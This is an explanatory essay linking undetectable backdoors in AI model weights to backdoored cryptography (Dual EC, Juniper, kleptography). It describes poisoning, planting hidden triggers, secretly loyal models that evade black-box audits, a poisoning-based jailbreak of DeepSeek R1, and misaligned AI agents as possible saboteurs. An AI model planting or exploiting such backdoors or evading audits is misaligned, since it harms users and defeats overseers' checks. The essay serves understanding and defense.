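# Undetectable sabotage of AI model weights, and what backdoored cryptography teaches about it

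## What would it mean to sabotage a cipher or an AI model undetectably?

Undetectable sabotage means deliberately weakening a system so that neither its users nor the experts who inspect it can tell it from a sound one. Cryptographers have worked on the problem since the 1990s, because a cipher can work well for its users and still be breakable by its designer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) extended the idea to AI, with formal definitions and proofs.

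In the paper's opening example, a bank wants software that decides whether to approve a loan based on the applicant's name, age, income, address and requested sum. Training such a classifier takes computing power and expertise, so the bank hires an outside firm called Snoogle. When the classifier arrives, the bank tests it on applications it had kept back, and it is as accurate as Snoogle promised. But Snoogle has secretly built it so that anyone who changes an application very slightly in the right way, say in the last digits of the requested sum, gets the loan. Snoogle can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service to people the bank would otherwise turn down.

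The accuracy test has almost no chance of catching this. Suppose a random application contains the secret alteration by chance once in 2^128 cases, a typical order of magnitude in cryptography. If a bank tested a billion applications (about 2^30), the probability that they would include one is about 2^-98. Making random changes to applications and watching for sudden changes in the verdict doesn't help much either, because almost none of those changes would match the secret alteration.

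### Models that anyone can download

Current AI models consist mostly of numbers called weights, which set how strongly each artificial neuron influences the next. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the model does well on many examples. In general, nobody can tell from reading the weights what the model will do. An inspector can't search billions of weights for a line of code that approves the loan when the secret sign is present, as they could with ordinary software.

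An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an international expert review, put the best of these models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in November 2025. A company that serves a model from its own computers can patch or withdraw it, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that no reliable method exists for stopping people from using and sharing weights they have already downloaded. The developer also cannot track those copies, and a single altered version can reach many users, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). So even an honest developer who discovers a backdoor after release cannot recall the model.

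Someone who downloads weights is in a position much like the bank's. They have the clear advantage of white-box access, meaning they can read every weight, while an auditor with black-box access can only send the model inputs and look at the outputs. But they did not choose the training data or specify the training procedure, and they rarely learn what random choices were made during training.

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone who knows its secret change or predict a system's behaviour. A trigger is an input that activates the backdoor. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to attacks on AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a small square of white pixels that makes an image classifier return the attacker's chosen label. In a language model, the trigger may be a word or a phrase.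 Triggers have to be rare in normal use, or users would enter them by accident.

A backdoor key is the secret needed to use a backdoor. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, that phrase is also the key, and an auditor who finds it can block it. Snoogle's key is more like a recipe that produces a different small alteration for every application, so blocking one alteration doesn't stop the backdoor from working with the others.

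Poisoning means planting a backdoor by altering the training data. The saboteur adds examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour, and the model learns the association during training. This is the most accessible method, because developers of large models collect text from all over the internet. Vassilev and colleagues also use "model poisoning" for altering the weights directly, but that requires a different kind of access and deserves a separate name.

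### What cryptography contributes

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In older systems, the sender and receiver had to share one secret key. Public-key cryptography, which dates from the 1970s, gives each person a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and a private key, which is needed to decrypt those messages. The keys are mathematically linked, but working out the private key from the public one would take impractically long. One widely used system relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers after they have been multiplied together, even though multiplying them is easy. A saboteur can exploit this asymmetry by leaving a public key inside a product. An inspector who finds it can tell that there is a backdoor but still can't work out the private key needed to use it.

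Digital signatures use the key pair in the other direction. The owner of the private key uses it to compute a signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature is valid. For the scheme to be secure, even a forger who has obtained valid signatures on many messages of their own choosing must have only a negligible chance of producing one for a new message. Goldwasser and two colleagues built the first scheme that provably met a standard of this kind in 1988, according to Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*. Snoogle's trick could work the same way. The altered digits would be a signature on the rest of the application, and the classifier would contain a checker for it. Snoogle could then sign any application it likes, while the bank could not feasibly find a valid signature by searching.

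Ciphers and AI training both depend on random numbers. Cryptographic keys must be hard to guess, so software draws them from a random number generator, which usually takes a short unpredictable seed and uses a fixed formula to stretch it into a long random-looking stream. Anyone who can predict the stream can recompute the keys, however good the cipher is. The generator is therefore an attractive place for a backdoor, and Dual_EC_DRBG, the best-known backdoored standard in cryptography, was a random number generator. AI training uses random numbers mainly to set the starting values of the weights. Vassilev and colleagues list the generator among the pieces of source code that an attacker might modify. In one of the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, the saboteur tampers only with the random numbers and runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data.

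"Undetectable" here relies on the idea of computational indistinguishability. Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable when no feasible test can tell which of them a sample came from. A loaded die can be distinguished from a fair one, because enough rolls reveal the bias. The output of a good pseudorandom generator can't feasibly be distinguished from true randomness, even though a 256-bit seed can produce at most 2^256 of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings of a million bits. With unlimited time, one could try every seed and see whether any of them produces the sample, but there are far too many seeds to do this in practice.

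The formal definition takes two distributions, P_n and Q_n, where n measures the size of the problem. They are computationally indistinguishable if, for every test A whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in n, the gap

|Pr[A(x) = 1 for x from P_n] − Pr[A(x) = 1 for x from Q_n]|

shrinks faster than 1/n^k for every k as n grows. In other words, no practical examiner does noticeably better than a coin toss. The guarantee is conditional, since proofs of it almost always assume that some particular mathematical problem is hard, and an unexpected algorithm for that problem would sink them. Statistical undetectability is stronger. There the two distributions are so nearly alike that no amount of computing separates them reliably.

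For an AI model, the two distributions are the weights that honest training produces and the weights that sabotaged training produces. Two honest runs on the same data with different random numbers end in different weights, so an auditor has no single correct copy to compare with the suspect model. The auditor can only ask whether an honest run could have produced it. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no feasible test can distinguish a model that contains it from a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions, that such backdoors exist for certain kinds of classifier.

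### Who could tamper with a released model

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) lists the ways a backdoor's secret can enter a model during development: through the labels on poisoned examples, training inputs crafted around the secret, the training randomness, or direct changes to the weights. Which of these a saboteur can use depends on their role in the development process.

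The developer has all of them. In *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) single out senior executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. A contractor may have as much control as Snoogle or very little, since some supply labelled data and others only rent out computers. A firm that must follow the client's training recipe exactly may still control the random numbers, which is enough to sabotage some simple networks undetectably.

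What insiders can access depends on their job. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about the data for post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behavior and skills, because it is mostly private and they think it probably gets less vetting than text from the web. An employee can also study the company's data filters and write examples that pass them. An AI agent that does research inside a company has similar access, and Banerjee and Aarne count misaligned agents among the possible saboteurs.

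An intruder who breaks in gets the same access as an insider, and can also train a backdoored version elsewhere and swap it for the real weights. Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely to try this because they have the money and patience, though getting caught would harm them diplomatically. Public training data is the easiest channel for outsiders to reach, since they need not break in, but it is a poor one for hiding a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher who goes by "Pliny the Liberator" put malicious text into public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which gave users a way around its safety guardrails. But an attacker cannot control whether such text survives filtering or has the intended effect. Kaneko adds a theoretical limit: a backdoor that enters through labels alone cannot have cryptographic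 strength, because a defender with white-box access and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule behind it. Getting those examples is a separate problem, and may be harder.

Banerjee and Aarne are not very worried about direct changes to the weights, apart from the swap. They argue that setting weights to zero or adding noise to them leaves traces that are clear when the developer compares the result with copies saved during training. That seems right if the damage is crude and the developer keeps good records. It offers little reassurance to people who download the model and have no saved copies to compare, or to anyone facing a saboteur who writes the weights more carefully.

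Finally, anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and upload the result. This saboteur controls every weight in the copy and the files that come with it, but has to persuade people that the copy is the original. In 2023 the company Mithril Security showed that this might take little persuasion. According to the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, the researchers edited an open model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon and otherwise behaved normally most of the time. They then put it on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under a name that closely resembled the real one.

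Criminals have used the same disguise. In May 2026 the security firm HiddenLayer reported, in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, that a fake OpenAI release had copied the real one's description almost word for word. Fadilpašić, in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*, reported 244,000 downloads before the fake was removed, though HiddenLayer thought the count it had seen earlier was probably inflated. The harm came from a script that accompanied the model and fetched password-stealing software. Security tools can look for malicious scripts, but they have much less to look for when the harm is in the weights.

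### Degrading a model and subverting it

A saboteur with any of this access must still choose between degrading the model and subverting it. A degraded model is less capable, less reliable or slower, while a subverted model serves someone else but still does its job well. Banerjee and Aarne use "sabotage" only for degradation, but the word ordinarily covers both.

Degraded performance is much easier to notice than a backdoor, because it shows up in performance monitoring and standard benchmarks. The same is true of ciphers. Users would soon abandon a cipher that garbled every tenth message, but they could go on using one for years if it worked flawlessly and also let its designer read their messages.

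Some kinds of subversion are harder to detect than others. Banerjee and Aarne note that a political slant in all of a model's output is fairly easy to expose, because an evaluator only has to keep asking about politics. A backdoor stays dormant until its trigger arrives, so the evaluator would have to guess the trigger. "Secret loyalties", which may need no trigger, are at the far end of this range. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosure to its operators, auditors or users. It reports that proof-of-concept versions that evade black-box auditing can already be trained into open-weight models.

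Anyone who finds an ordinary flaw can exploit it, including the saboteur's rivals, but a well-made backdoor with a key can be exploited almost only by someone who holds the key. A state will want that added protection when its own banks and ministries use the product it weakens.

The bank could have retrained its classifier, at some expense, with people it trusted. Nearly everyone who downloads a large open-weight model lacks the means to retrain it. They can test the model, study its weights and decide how far to trust its publisher. In 2023, Or Zamir, one of Goldwasser's co-authors, suggested to Quanta Magazine one direction for dealing with a backdoor that nobody can find, which is to scrub the network without detecting anything. He compared such methods to hand sanitizer, which people use without checking whether their hands are dirty.

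## Which cryptographic standards were backdoored, and how did it come out?

People who rely on a cryptographic standard mostly have to trust whoever made it, as do people who download a model. Many software developers trusted NIST for random number generators, and NIST trusted the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's communications and spies on other people's. The best-documented case of apparent sabotage under this arrangement is Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator that the NSA supplied and NIST made a standard in June 2006.

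### Two points and a secret number

Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC) works with points on an elliptic curve. Here, a curve is a very large but finite set of points, each a pair of whole numbers (x, y) that satisfies a fixed equation, together with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding s copies of a point P together gives the multiple sP. A computer can do this quickly even when s is 256 bits long, but nobody knows a practical way to find s from P and sP. Cryptographers call finding s the discrete logarithm problem, and much of today's cryptography depends on it being hard.

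The standard fixes two public points, P and Q. The user's software starts from a secret random number s₀, called the state. In each round it multiplies P by the state to get a new state, then multiplies Q by the new state to get an output. With x(…) standing for the x-coordinate of a point, the first two rounds are:

s₁ = x(s₀P), r₁ = x(s₁Q)

s₂ = x(s₁P), r₂ = x(s₂Q)

The software drops the top 16 bits of each r and outputs the other 240 as random numbers. Someone who sees r₁ needs s₂ to predict r₂. Ordinarily r₁ doesn't help, because recovering s₁ from s₁Q means solving the discrete logarithm problem.

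But suppose they know a number d such that P = dQ. They can work out the point s₁Q from r₁, since the curve's equation gives the y-coordinate (up to a sign that doesn't matter here). Then they multiply by d:

d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P

The x-coordinate of s₁P is s₂, the generator's next state. An attacker who has s₂ can run the public algorithm and get every later output without learning s₁, at least until the software mixes in fresh randomness. They need at most 65,536 guesses to recover the 16 missing bits, and a little more output shows which guess was right. When Shumow and Ferguson tried this with points of their own in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, 32 bytes of output were enough every time.

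On NIST's curves, such a d exists for any P and Q, even honestly chosen ones, but it is a backdoor only if someone knows it. A designer who chose a secret number first and computed Q from it would know d, while everyone else would have to solve the discrete logarithm problem to find it. Q would then be a public key in a published standard, and d would be the backdoor key. Nobody else can check whether the designer kept d. If someone published d, anyone could confirm it with one multiplication, but the fact that nobody has published it doesn't prove that nobody knows it.

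An attacker needs to see some of the generator's output, which common protocols reveal. When a web server sets up an encrypted connection, it sends some random numbers unencrypted and keeps others as secret keys, often drawing both from the same generator. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe tests in which they and others replaced P and Q in real software with their own values and recovered the secret keys. On a 16-processor cluster, this took under three seconds for one version of a widely sold library and about an hour for another. They posted the results in April 2014. A month later, Richard George, a retired NSA technical director, told a conference that he had challenged critics to do this and that no one had.

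### From the first draft to the withdrawal

The first warnings were private. In October 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer and one of the standard's two listed authors, emailed Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that it was "in essence" the public key for some random private key. He added that Q could also have been generated openly, but the NSA had "kyboshed" that idea and he was not allowed to discuss it in public. Kelsey said ten years later that he hadn't seen at the time why this mattered. He knew the mathematics was beyond him. In an internal draft he wrote "here's the limit of my competence" and asked whether "one of the NSA guys" could look the passage over.

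Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone, of the Canadian company Certicom, did see why it mattered, and in January 2005 they applied for a patent on using the backdoor and on avoiding it. The US patent office sent the application to the Department of Defense for a secrecy review, so according to Bernstein and colleagues, the NSA knew of the backdoor by April 2005 at the latest. The application became public in July 2006, but few people noticed it until December 2013. Brown later said he had expected publicity about the backdoor to make NIST drop the default points.

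Public criticism, meanwhile, focused on other flaws. In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian mathematician, showed that the output was measurably biased, and in May Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko improved his attack. The generator was also thousands of times slower than its rivals. The obvious fix for the bias, releasing far fewer bits per round, would also have closed the backdoor, because each withheld bit doubles the number of guesses needed to exploit it. NIST published the standard in June 2006 without fixing the bias. By then the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had also adopted Dual EC, after the United States objected to ISO's entire draft and submitted a 153-page replacement.

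Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, described the backdoor in a short talk at the Crypto conference in August 2007. They said in their slides that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor on purpose, and that they didn't know whether the designer had the secret number. In November, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor". NIST responded that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, or ever would, so it was keeping the algorithm.

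Users could in theory protect themselves by generating their own P and Q, and NIST explained how in an appendix. But NIST recommended against doing so, and a product could get the government's security certification only if it used the original points, which the NSA had supplied.

By the end of 2007, most cryptographers assumed that nobody would use Dual EC. They learned otherwise in September 2013, when Ball, Borger and other reporters from *The Guardian*, *The New York Times* and ProPublica used documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden to describe a secret NSA campaign against encryption. NIST's records showed Dual EC in dozens of commercial products. NIST advised against using it that month, dropped it from its draft guidance in April 2014 during a wider review of its standards work, and made the removal final in June 2015.

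The most important of those products was BSAFE, a toolkit that RSA Security sold to other software makers. RSA had made Dual EC the default generator in 2004, two years before NIST approved it. Menn (2013), in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer*, reported for Reuters that the NSA had arranged a secret $10 million contract with RSA. Computerworld, citing the same report, noted that this was more than a third of what the relevant division had earned in the previous year. In a reply quoted in Schneier's *NSA Spying*, RSA "categorically" denied a secret contract to put a *known flawed* generator into BSAFE, but did not deny that there had been a payment. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, called the reply an "artfully worded quasi-denial".

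### What is on record and what people infer

The mathematics is certain, and the points' NSA origin is well documented. Kelsey has confirmed it publicly, and by his account the agency said it had generated them "in a secure, classified way". The 2004 email and the certification rule are public, and RSA confirms the date of the default.

The evidence that the NSA built the backdoor deliberately is somewhat weaker. *The New York Times* wrote that classified memos "appear to confirm" it, and that the NSA had privately called its push for international adoption "a challenge in finesse", but the newspaper did not publish the memos. The reporting on the $10 million contract relies on anonymous sources. No outsider has ever seen d, so the claim that the NSA kept it is an inference, and the claim that the agency used it to read anyone's messages is a further inference.

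George offered an innocent explanation in 2014, saying that the NSA wanted the generator in the standard for its own use and assumed that nobody else would touch something so ugly and slow. This is hard to reconcile with paying a company to make it the default, if the NSA did that, and it doesn't explain why Johnson had to keep quiet about an openly generated Q. Two technical changes also count against George's explanation. Under the 2006 version, software that mixed in fresh input with every request often broke the backdoor by accident. In March 2007, NIST added a step that made the backdoor work again in such software. The official purpose was to protect past outputs if someone stole the generator's state, but Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler way of doing that which would not have helped an attacker. Then in 2008 an NSA employee co-wrote a proposal called Extended Random, which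 would have made web connections reveal more random data. It had no convincing security rationale, and it reduced the attack from about 2^31 steps to about 2^15.

Each of these could have an innocent explanation. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *The strange story of "Extended Random"* that you never get absolute proof in such cases and have to look for patterns of unlikely coincidences. By that standard, the evidence for deliberate design is very strong, but the evidence that the NSA made heavy use of the backdoor is much weaker. The closest thing to an official admission came in January 2015, when the NSA's director of research, Michael Wertheimer, called the failure to drop support for Dual EC after 2007 "regrettable".

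### Juniper

Juniper Networks sold NetScreen devices, which organisations including the US federal government used to run virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted tunnels across the internet. In December 2015 the company announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the devices' operating system, that could let an attacker decrypt VPN traffic. It said little else. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2016), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, worked out what had happened from dozens of old versions of the software, and they retold the story in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*

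In October 2008, Juniper released a version of ScreenOS that used Dual EC with its own point Q. A custom Q is safe only if nobody knows the matching d, and Juniper has never explained how it made this one. As a second safeguard, Juniper intended ScreenOS to run Dual EC's output through an older generator and use only that generator's output, so an attacker would never see the raw Dual EC output that the attack requires.

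The second generator never ran, because two routines in the program shared a counter. The first left it at 32, and the second was written to stop once the counter passed 31. The routines also shared a storage area, which still held the raw Dual EC output when the rest of the system read its random numbers from it. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS missed this, and several experienced researchers who already suspected a bug missed it at first too. The same release lengthened, from 20 bytes to 32, one of the random values that each device sends in the open, which gave an attacker more than the roughly 26 bytes needed. As far as Checkoway and colleagues could tell, Juniper's own engineers made all these changes, for reasons nobody outside the company knows.

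Then, before the releases of August and September 2012, an intruder got into Juniper's source code, replaced Q with a different point, and changed the expected answer in a self-test so that the device would still pass. These two edits were enough to stop anyone who knew the d for Juniper's original Q from decrypting the traffic, and presumably to let the intruder decrypt it instead. In October 2013, after the Snowden reports, Juniper wrongly assured customers that ScreenOS used the company's own points and passed all output through the second generator.

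Juniper's first fix in 2015 restored its old Q. The company agreed to remove Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' findings. To check their account, Checkoway and colleagues bought a NetScreen device, installed a Q for which they knew d, and set up three VPN connections in different configurations. They decrypted each connection using only its recorded traffic.

The NSA uses the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for a weakness that only its makers can exploit. The idea goes back at least to 1993, when the agency openly proposed Clipper, an encryption chip with a spare key for the government. Mathematically, Dual EC was a good candidate for a NOBUS weakness. Anyone who could compute d for the NSA's points could break elliptic-curve cryptography in general, and as far as the public knows, nobody can.

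But the discrete logarithm problem only stops people who can't change Q. The intruder at Juniper didn't need to solve it because they could replace Q. Adding a decryption mechanism to a product that has none usually takes extensive changes, which reviewers might spot, but this intruder only changed constants in a mechanism that was already there. No test of the output could have revealed the swap, since the numbers look equally random with either Q.

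An intruder who can edit source code can do harm without an existing backdoor, and somebody also added a secret administrator password to ScreenOS, no later than April 2013. But using that password means logging in to the device, and researchers identified it quickly once Juniper had announced that something was wrong. The changed Q let the intruder read traffic by listening from a distance. Nobody may have known the d for Juniper's own Q, so the intruder may not have taken the mechanism from anyone. The objection to NOBUS still holds, because the makers of a backdoor can keep it to themselves only as long as they control every product that contains it, and the makers of Dual EC did not control Juniper's source code.

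### Numbers with nothing up their sleeve

Johnson's idea of generating Q openly was a standard precaution. Cryptographers call a constant produced by an open, natural-looking procedure a "nothing-up-my-sleeve" number. They usually start from something like the digits of π, which no designer could have arranged to suit a secret purpose. In 2005, a group called Brainpool published a set of elliptic curves it had derived from π and e.

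This would have worked very well for Dual EC. A hash function scrambles any text into a fixed-length number that looks random. If NIST had used one to turn a public phrase into the point Q, finding d would have been as hard for the NSA as for everyone else. Trying other phrases would not have helped the NSA, because each phrase gives a new Q with an unknown d.

The precaution protects less well against a weak curve. Suppose a designer secretly knows that one curve in 20,000 is easy to break. They could choose among 20 famous constants, 10 hash functions, 10 ways of writing out the digits and 10 ways of turning the result into a curve. That makes 20,000 recipes, each of which would look reasonable. The designer can try them all in private, expect to find about one weak curve, and publish its recipe as if it were their first choice.

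*How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) describes the general case. A central authority called Jerry publishes a curve E, a point P and some supporting data S. The public accepts them if A(E, P, S) equals 1, where the function A represents whatever people find convincing. To sabotage the standard, Jerry needs a weak curve that passes A. If one curve in N is weak, he needs about N candidates that the public would accept. A natural-looking constant is therefore reassuring only to the extent that people can count the alternatives they would also have accepted.

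### The curves that turned out to be clean

The name Jerry was probably deliberate. NIST published its own elliptic curves in 2000, and much of the web's security now depends on them. Dual EC uses one of them, P-256. The curves have the form y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p), and the number b comes from hashing a "seed". Hashing stops a designer from choosing a weak b first and working back to a seed that produces it, but the designer can still try an enormous number of seeds until one gives a weak b. The NSA had supplied the seeds without explanation, and the one for P-256 is a 40-character string beginning C49D3608.

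Suspicion grew after the Snowden reports. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, recounts that Daniel Bernstein wrote to Jerry Solinas of the NSA in September 2014 to ask where the seeds came from. Solinas answered that he had hashed a humorous English sentence but couldn't remember which. In the version Anthropic quotes, it was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". People tried to guess the sentence for years. Solinas died in early 2023, and that October the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty of $12,288 for the answer, tripled if the winner gave it to a non-profit.

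A team at the AI company Anthropic claimed the bounty in October 2026, with help from its model Claude, and donated it. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that the seeds came from timestamps, not from a sentence. The program that generated them started drand48, an ordinary random number generator found on Unix computers, from the current time in seconds. It then tried each successive 20-byte block of output as a seed until one gave a usable curve. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the published seeds with his own version of the program. The P-256 seed was the 1,842nd candidate from a run that began at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Generating secret keys this way would be unsafe, because an attacker could guess them from the date, but these seeds were public.

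The clock matters because it limits how many seeds the NSA could have chosen from. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998. If the NSA could have picked any of them, and then any of the first 16 suitable seeds from each, it would have had about a billion options, or 2^30. Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to exploit the choice of seed, but it needed 2^70 options. Valsorda concludes that the discovery rules out their method completely.

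Someone with a billion options could still expect to find a curve with a weakness that affects one in a billion. But public researchers have studied these curves for more than 25 years without finding such a weakness, and Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in 2015 that the NSA was unlikely to have known of one that everybody else had missed. The procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the others are missing. Valsorda suspects an old bug, among other possibilities, and his figure of 16 suitable seeds makes a generous allowance for the missing ones.

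The same agency supplied both sets of unexplained constants, and outsiders had similar grounds for suspecting each, but almost certainly only one was a backdoor. The missing explanation was a good reason to ask questions in both cases, but it was not enough to show which set was backdoored.

### How long it took

Certicom's researchers found the Dual EC backdoor through mathematical analysis within about seven months of the June 2004 draft, and the public heard of it in August 2007. The mathematics could not show intent, and NIST was unwilling to withdraw a standard over a mere possibility. It withdrew Dual EC only after documents leaked in 2013. Tests of the generator's output had exposed a bias early on, but that was a separate fault.

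Juniper shipped the altered code for more than three years before finding it in its own review. The 2008 flaws that made the alteration worthwhile lasted seven years. Juniper's reviewers could read the source code. Outsiders had only the finished software, but once they knew there was something to find, they could compare successive releases and spot the changed constants.

The seeds took 29 years to explain, mostly because nobody had kept a record. Solinas misremembered what he had done, and the colleague who wrote the code had forgotten the details. When the engineer Steve Weis filed a freedom of information request, NIST replied in September 2019 that it had no documents on the matter, even though it had recommended the curves itself. Weis noted the reply with some disbelief in *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*.

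## How do cryptographers define a subversion that users cannot detect?

Dual EC was a flawed standard, so every product that followed it had the same weakness. A saboteur can also leave a sound standard alone and tamper with a product that implements it. Cryptographers developed most of their definitions of undetectable sabotage for tampered products. The definitions grew out of the observation that when an algorithm can choose among several correct outputs, its choice can carry a message.

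### Counting missiles without finding them

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, made this observation while working on an arms-control plan. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Each silo's report would carry a digital signature that the Soviets could verify and the Americans could not forge.

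ScienceBlogs (2018) describes a plan in which trucks would shuttle 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, often carrying dummy loads, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. Each silo would hold a sealed unit with a missile sensor and a cryptographic module built by the Soviets. Simmons realised that the module could produce valid answers that also carried extra information. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000, so the Soviets would have needed only a very small leak to learn which silos to target.

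Parts of this story are uncertain. Klaus Schmeh, who wrote the ScienceBlogs account, admits that he can't figure out how Simmons's original method worked, and one of his readers thinks Simmons may have confused the Minuteman with a later missile. The United States never used the plan, which Simmons attributed to its cost.

Simmons named the hidden channel a subliminal channel. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains it with a one-bit example. Two parties exchange encrypted messages through a host, who allows this only because he has the decryption key and can check that each message is the one he expects. But the sender secretly has two encryption keys, and the host's key decrypts ciphertexts from both to the same message. The sender uses one key to signal a 0 and the other to signal a 1. The receiver, who knows both keys, encrypts the message with each and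 sees which result matches the ciphertext that arrived. The host concludes that nothing was hidden in the message, "which, technically speaking, is true", because the sender conveys the bit through the choice of ciphertext.

Digital signatures can hide much more, because many signature schemes use a fresh random number each time. In one that Taher ElGamal had recently proposed, the signer has a private key u and publishes a prime p and a base w. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random r, computes x = w^r (mod p), and finds the y that satisfies

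m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

The signature is the pair (x, y). If the signer puts a hidden message h in place of r, the signature still passes every check. A receiver who knows u can then solve the equation for h:

h = (m − ux)/y (mod p − 1)

The hidden message can be as long as the visible one. To compute h from x, an outsider would have to solve a discrete logarithm problem like the one that protects Dual EC's secret number. But the receiver needs the signer's private key, and anyone who has that key can forge the signer's signatures.

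### Why taking the device apart doesn't help

In Simmons's examples, the sender knows about the hidden message. A saboteur has to make the victim's device send it without the victim's knowledge. Adam Young and Moti Yung worked out how to do this in 1996 and soon named the subject kleptography. *Substitution Attacks against Message Authentication* (Armour and Poettering, 2019) describes Young and Yung's saboteur as designing an algorithm whose outputs are computationally indistinguishable from those of a trusted one but leak the user's private key, on the same principle as Simmons's channels.

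If a manufacturer disguises the leak with an ordinary secret key and stores that key in every device, an engineer who takes one device apart can find the key and read the leaks from all of them.

Young and Yung solved this by putting only the saboteur's *public* key in the device. The device uses this key to encrypt the user's secret, or enough of it to reconstruct the rest. The result looks like a random number, and the device uses it where an unsabotaged device would use a random number. The saboteur picks it out of the device's normal output and decrypts it with the matching private key, which was never in the device. An engineer who takes the device apart finds only the public key, which can't decrypt any of the leaks, even those recorded years earlier.

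Young and Yung showed how this could work in several systems, including RSA, the public-key system based on multiplying primes. A sabotaged RSA device generates key pairs that work normally, but the saboteur can compute the user's private key from the public key. Young and Yung called the mechanism a "secretly embedded trapdoor with universal protection". "Universal" means that the protection keeps out everyone except the saboteur, even people who know exactly how the device works.

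The backdoor doesn't keep out someone who can rewrite the device's software, because they can replace the saboteur's public key with their own, much as the intruder at Juniper replaced Q. It is also undetectable only to people who judge the device by its inputs and outputs. This restriction is realistic for smartcards and security chips, which manufacturers deliberately make hard to open.

### Two guessing games

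Some cryptographers dismissed kleptography as far-fetched until the Snowden documents appeared. Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway (2014), in *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance*, revisited it with new definitions and a new name, the algorithm-substitution attack. They studied symmetric encryption, which uses one shared key and protects most data once a connection is running. They had no evidence that any agency was carrying out such attacks. They thought closed-source software was the obvious target, but that open-source software might be vulnerable too, because cryptographic libraries are very complex and few experts review them.

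An honest encryption algorithm E takes the user's key K and a message M and returns a ciphertext. The attack replaces E with a subverted algorithm E′, which takes K and M and also a key S that belongs to the saboteur. The definitions then take the form of two games. In both, a referee secretly tosses a coin and encrypts everything with E if it lands heads, or with E′ if it lands tails. The player asks for encryptions of any messages they like, looks at the ciphertexts, and guesses how the coin landed. Their score, called the advantage, is

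2 × Pr[the guess is right] − 1

which is 0 for a blind guess and 1 for a player who is always right.

In the detection game, the player represents the users and knows every user's key but not S. Later papers call this player a watchdog. The subversion is undetectable if no practical test achieves more than a negligible advantage. In the surveillance game, the player is the saboteur, who knows S but none of the users' keys. An encryption scheme resists surveillance if the saboteur's advantage is small for every possible E′.

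Users care about whether the saboteur can read their messages. Cryptographers deliberately set a stricter standard, which is that the saboteur can't recognise their own algorithm. A saboteur who can't tell whether the substitution has happened can't be learning anything from it.

The detection game is useful mainly when the advantage is small. Bellare and colleagues point out that a large advantage wouldn't mean that real users would catch the saboteur, because they probably wouldn't know what to look for. A negligible advantage shows that users have no hope of finding the subversion by studying ciphertexts, even with their own keys, so they would have to reverse-engineer the code to find it.

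Bellare and colleagues add one rule, called decryptability. The receiver's ordinary software, using only K, must always recover the right message from any ciphertext E′ produces. Without a rule like this, no scheme could resist surveillance, because E′ could attach the user's key to every ciphertext.

### Randomness leaves room for a leak

Most encryption schemes use a fresh random number for every message. Otherwise, encrypting "yes" twice would produce the same ciphertext twice, and an eavesdropper would notice the repetition. Many schemes send the random number openly alongside the ciphertext, because the receiver needs it for decryption and it doesn't need to be secret.

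A subverted algorithm can send an encryption of the user's key under S in place of that random number. The receiver's software works as usual, and the number looks random to anyone who doesn't know S. The saboteur needs to intercept only one such ciphertext to get the user's key, which decrypts all the others. In 2003 Goh, Boneh, Pinkas and Golle had already described a similar way to add hidden key recovery to the protocols that protect web traffic, and remarked that users would not notice it.

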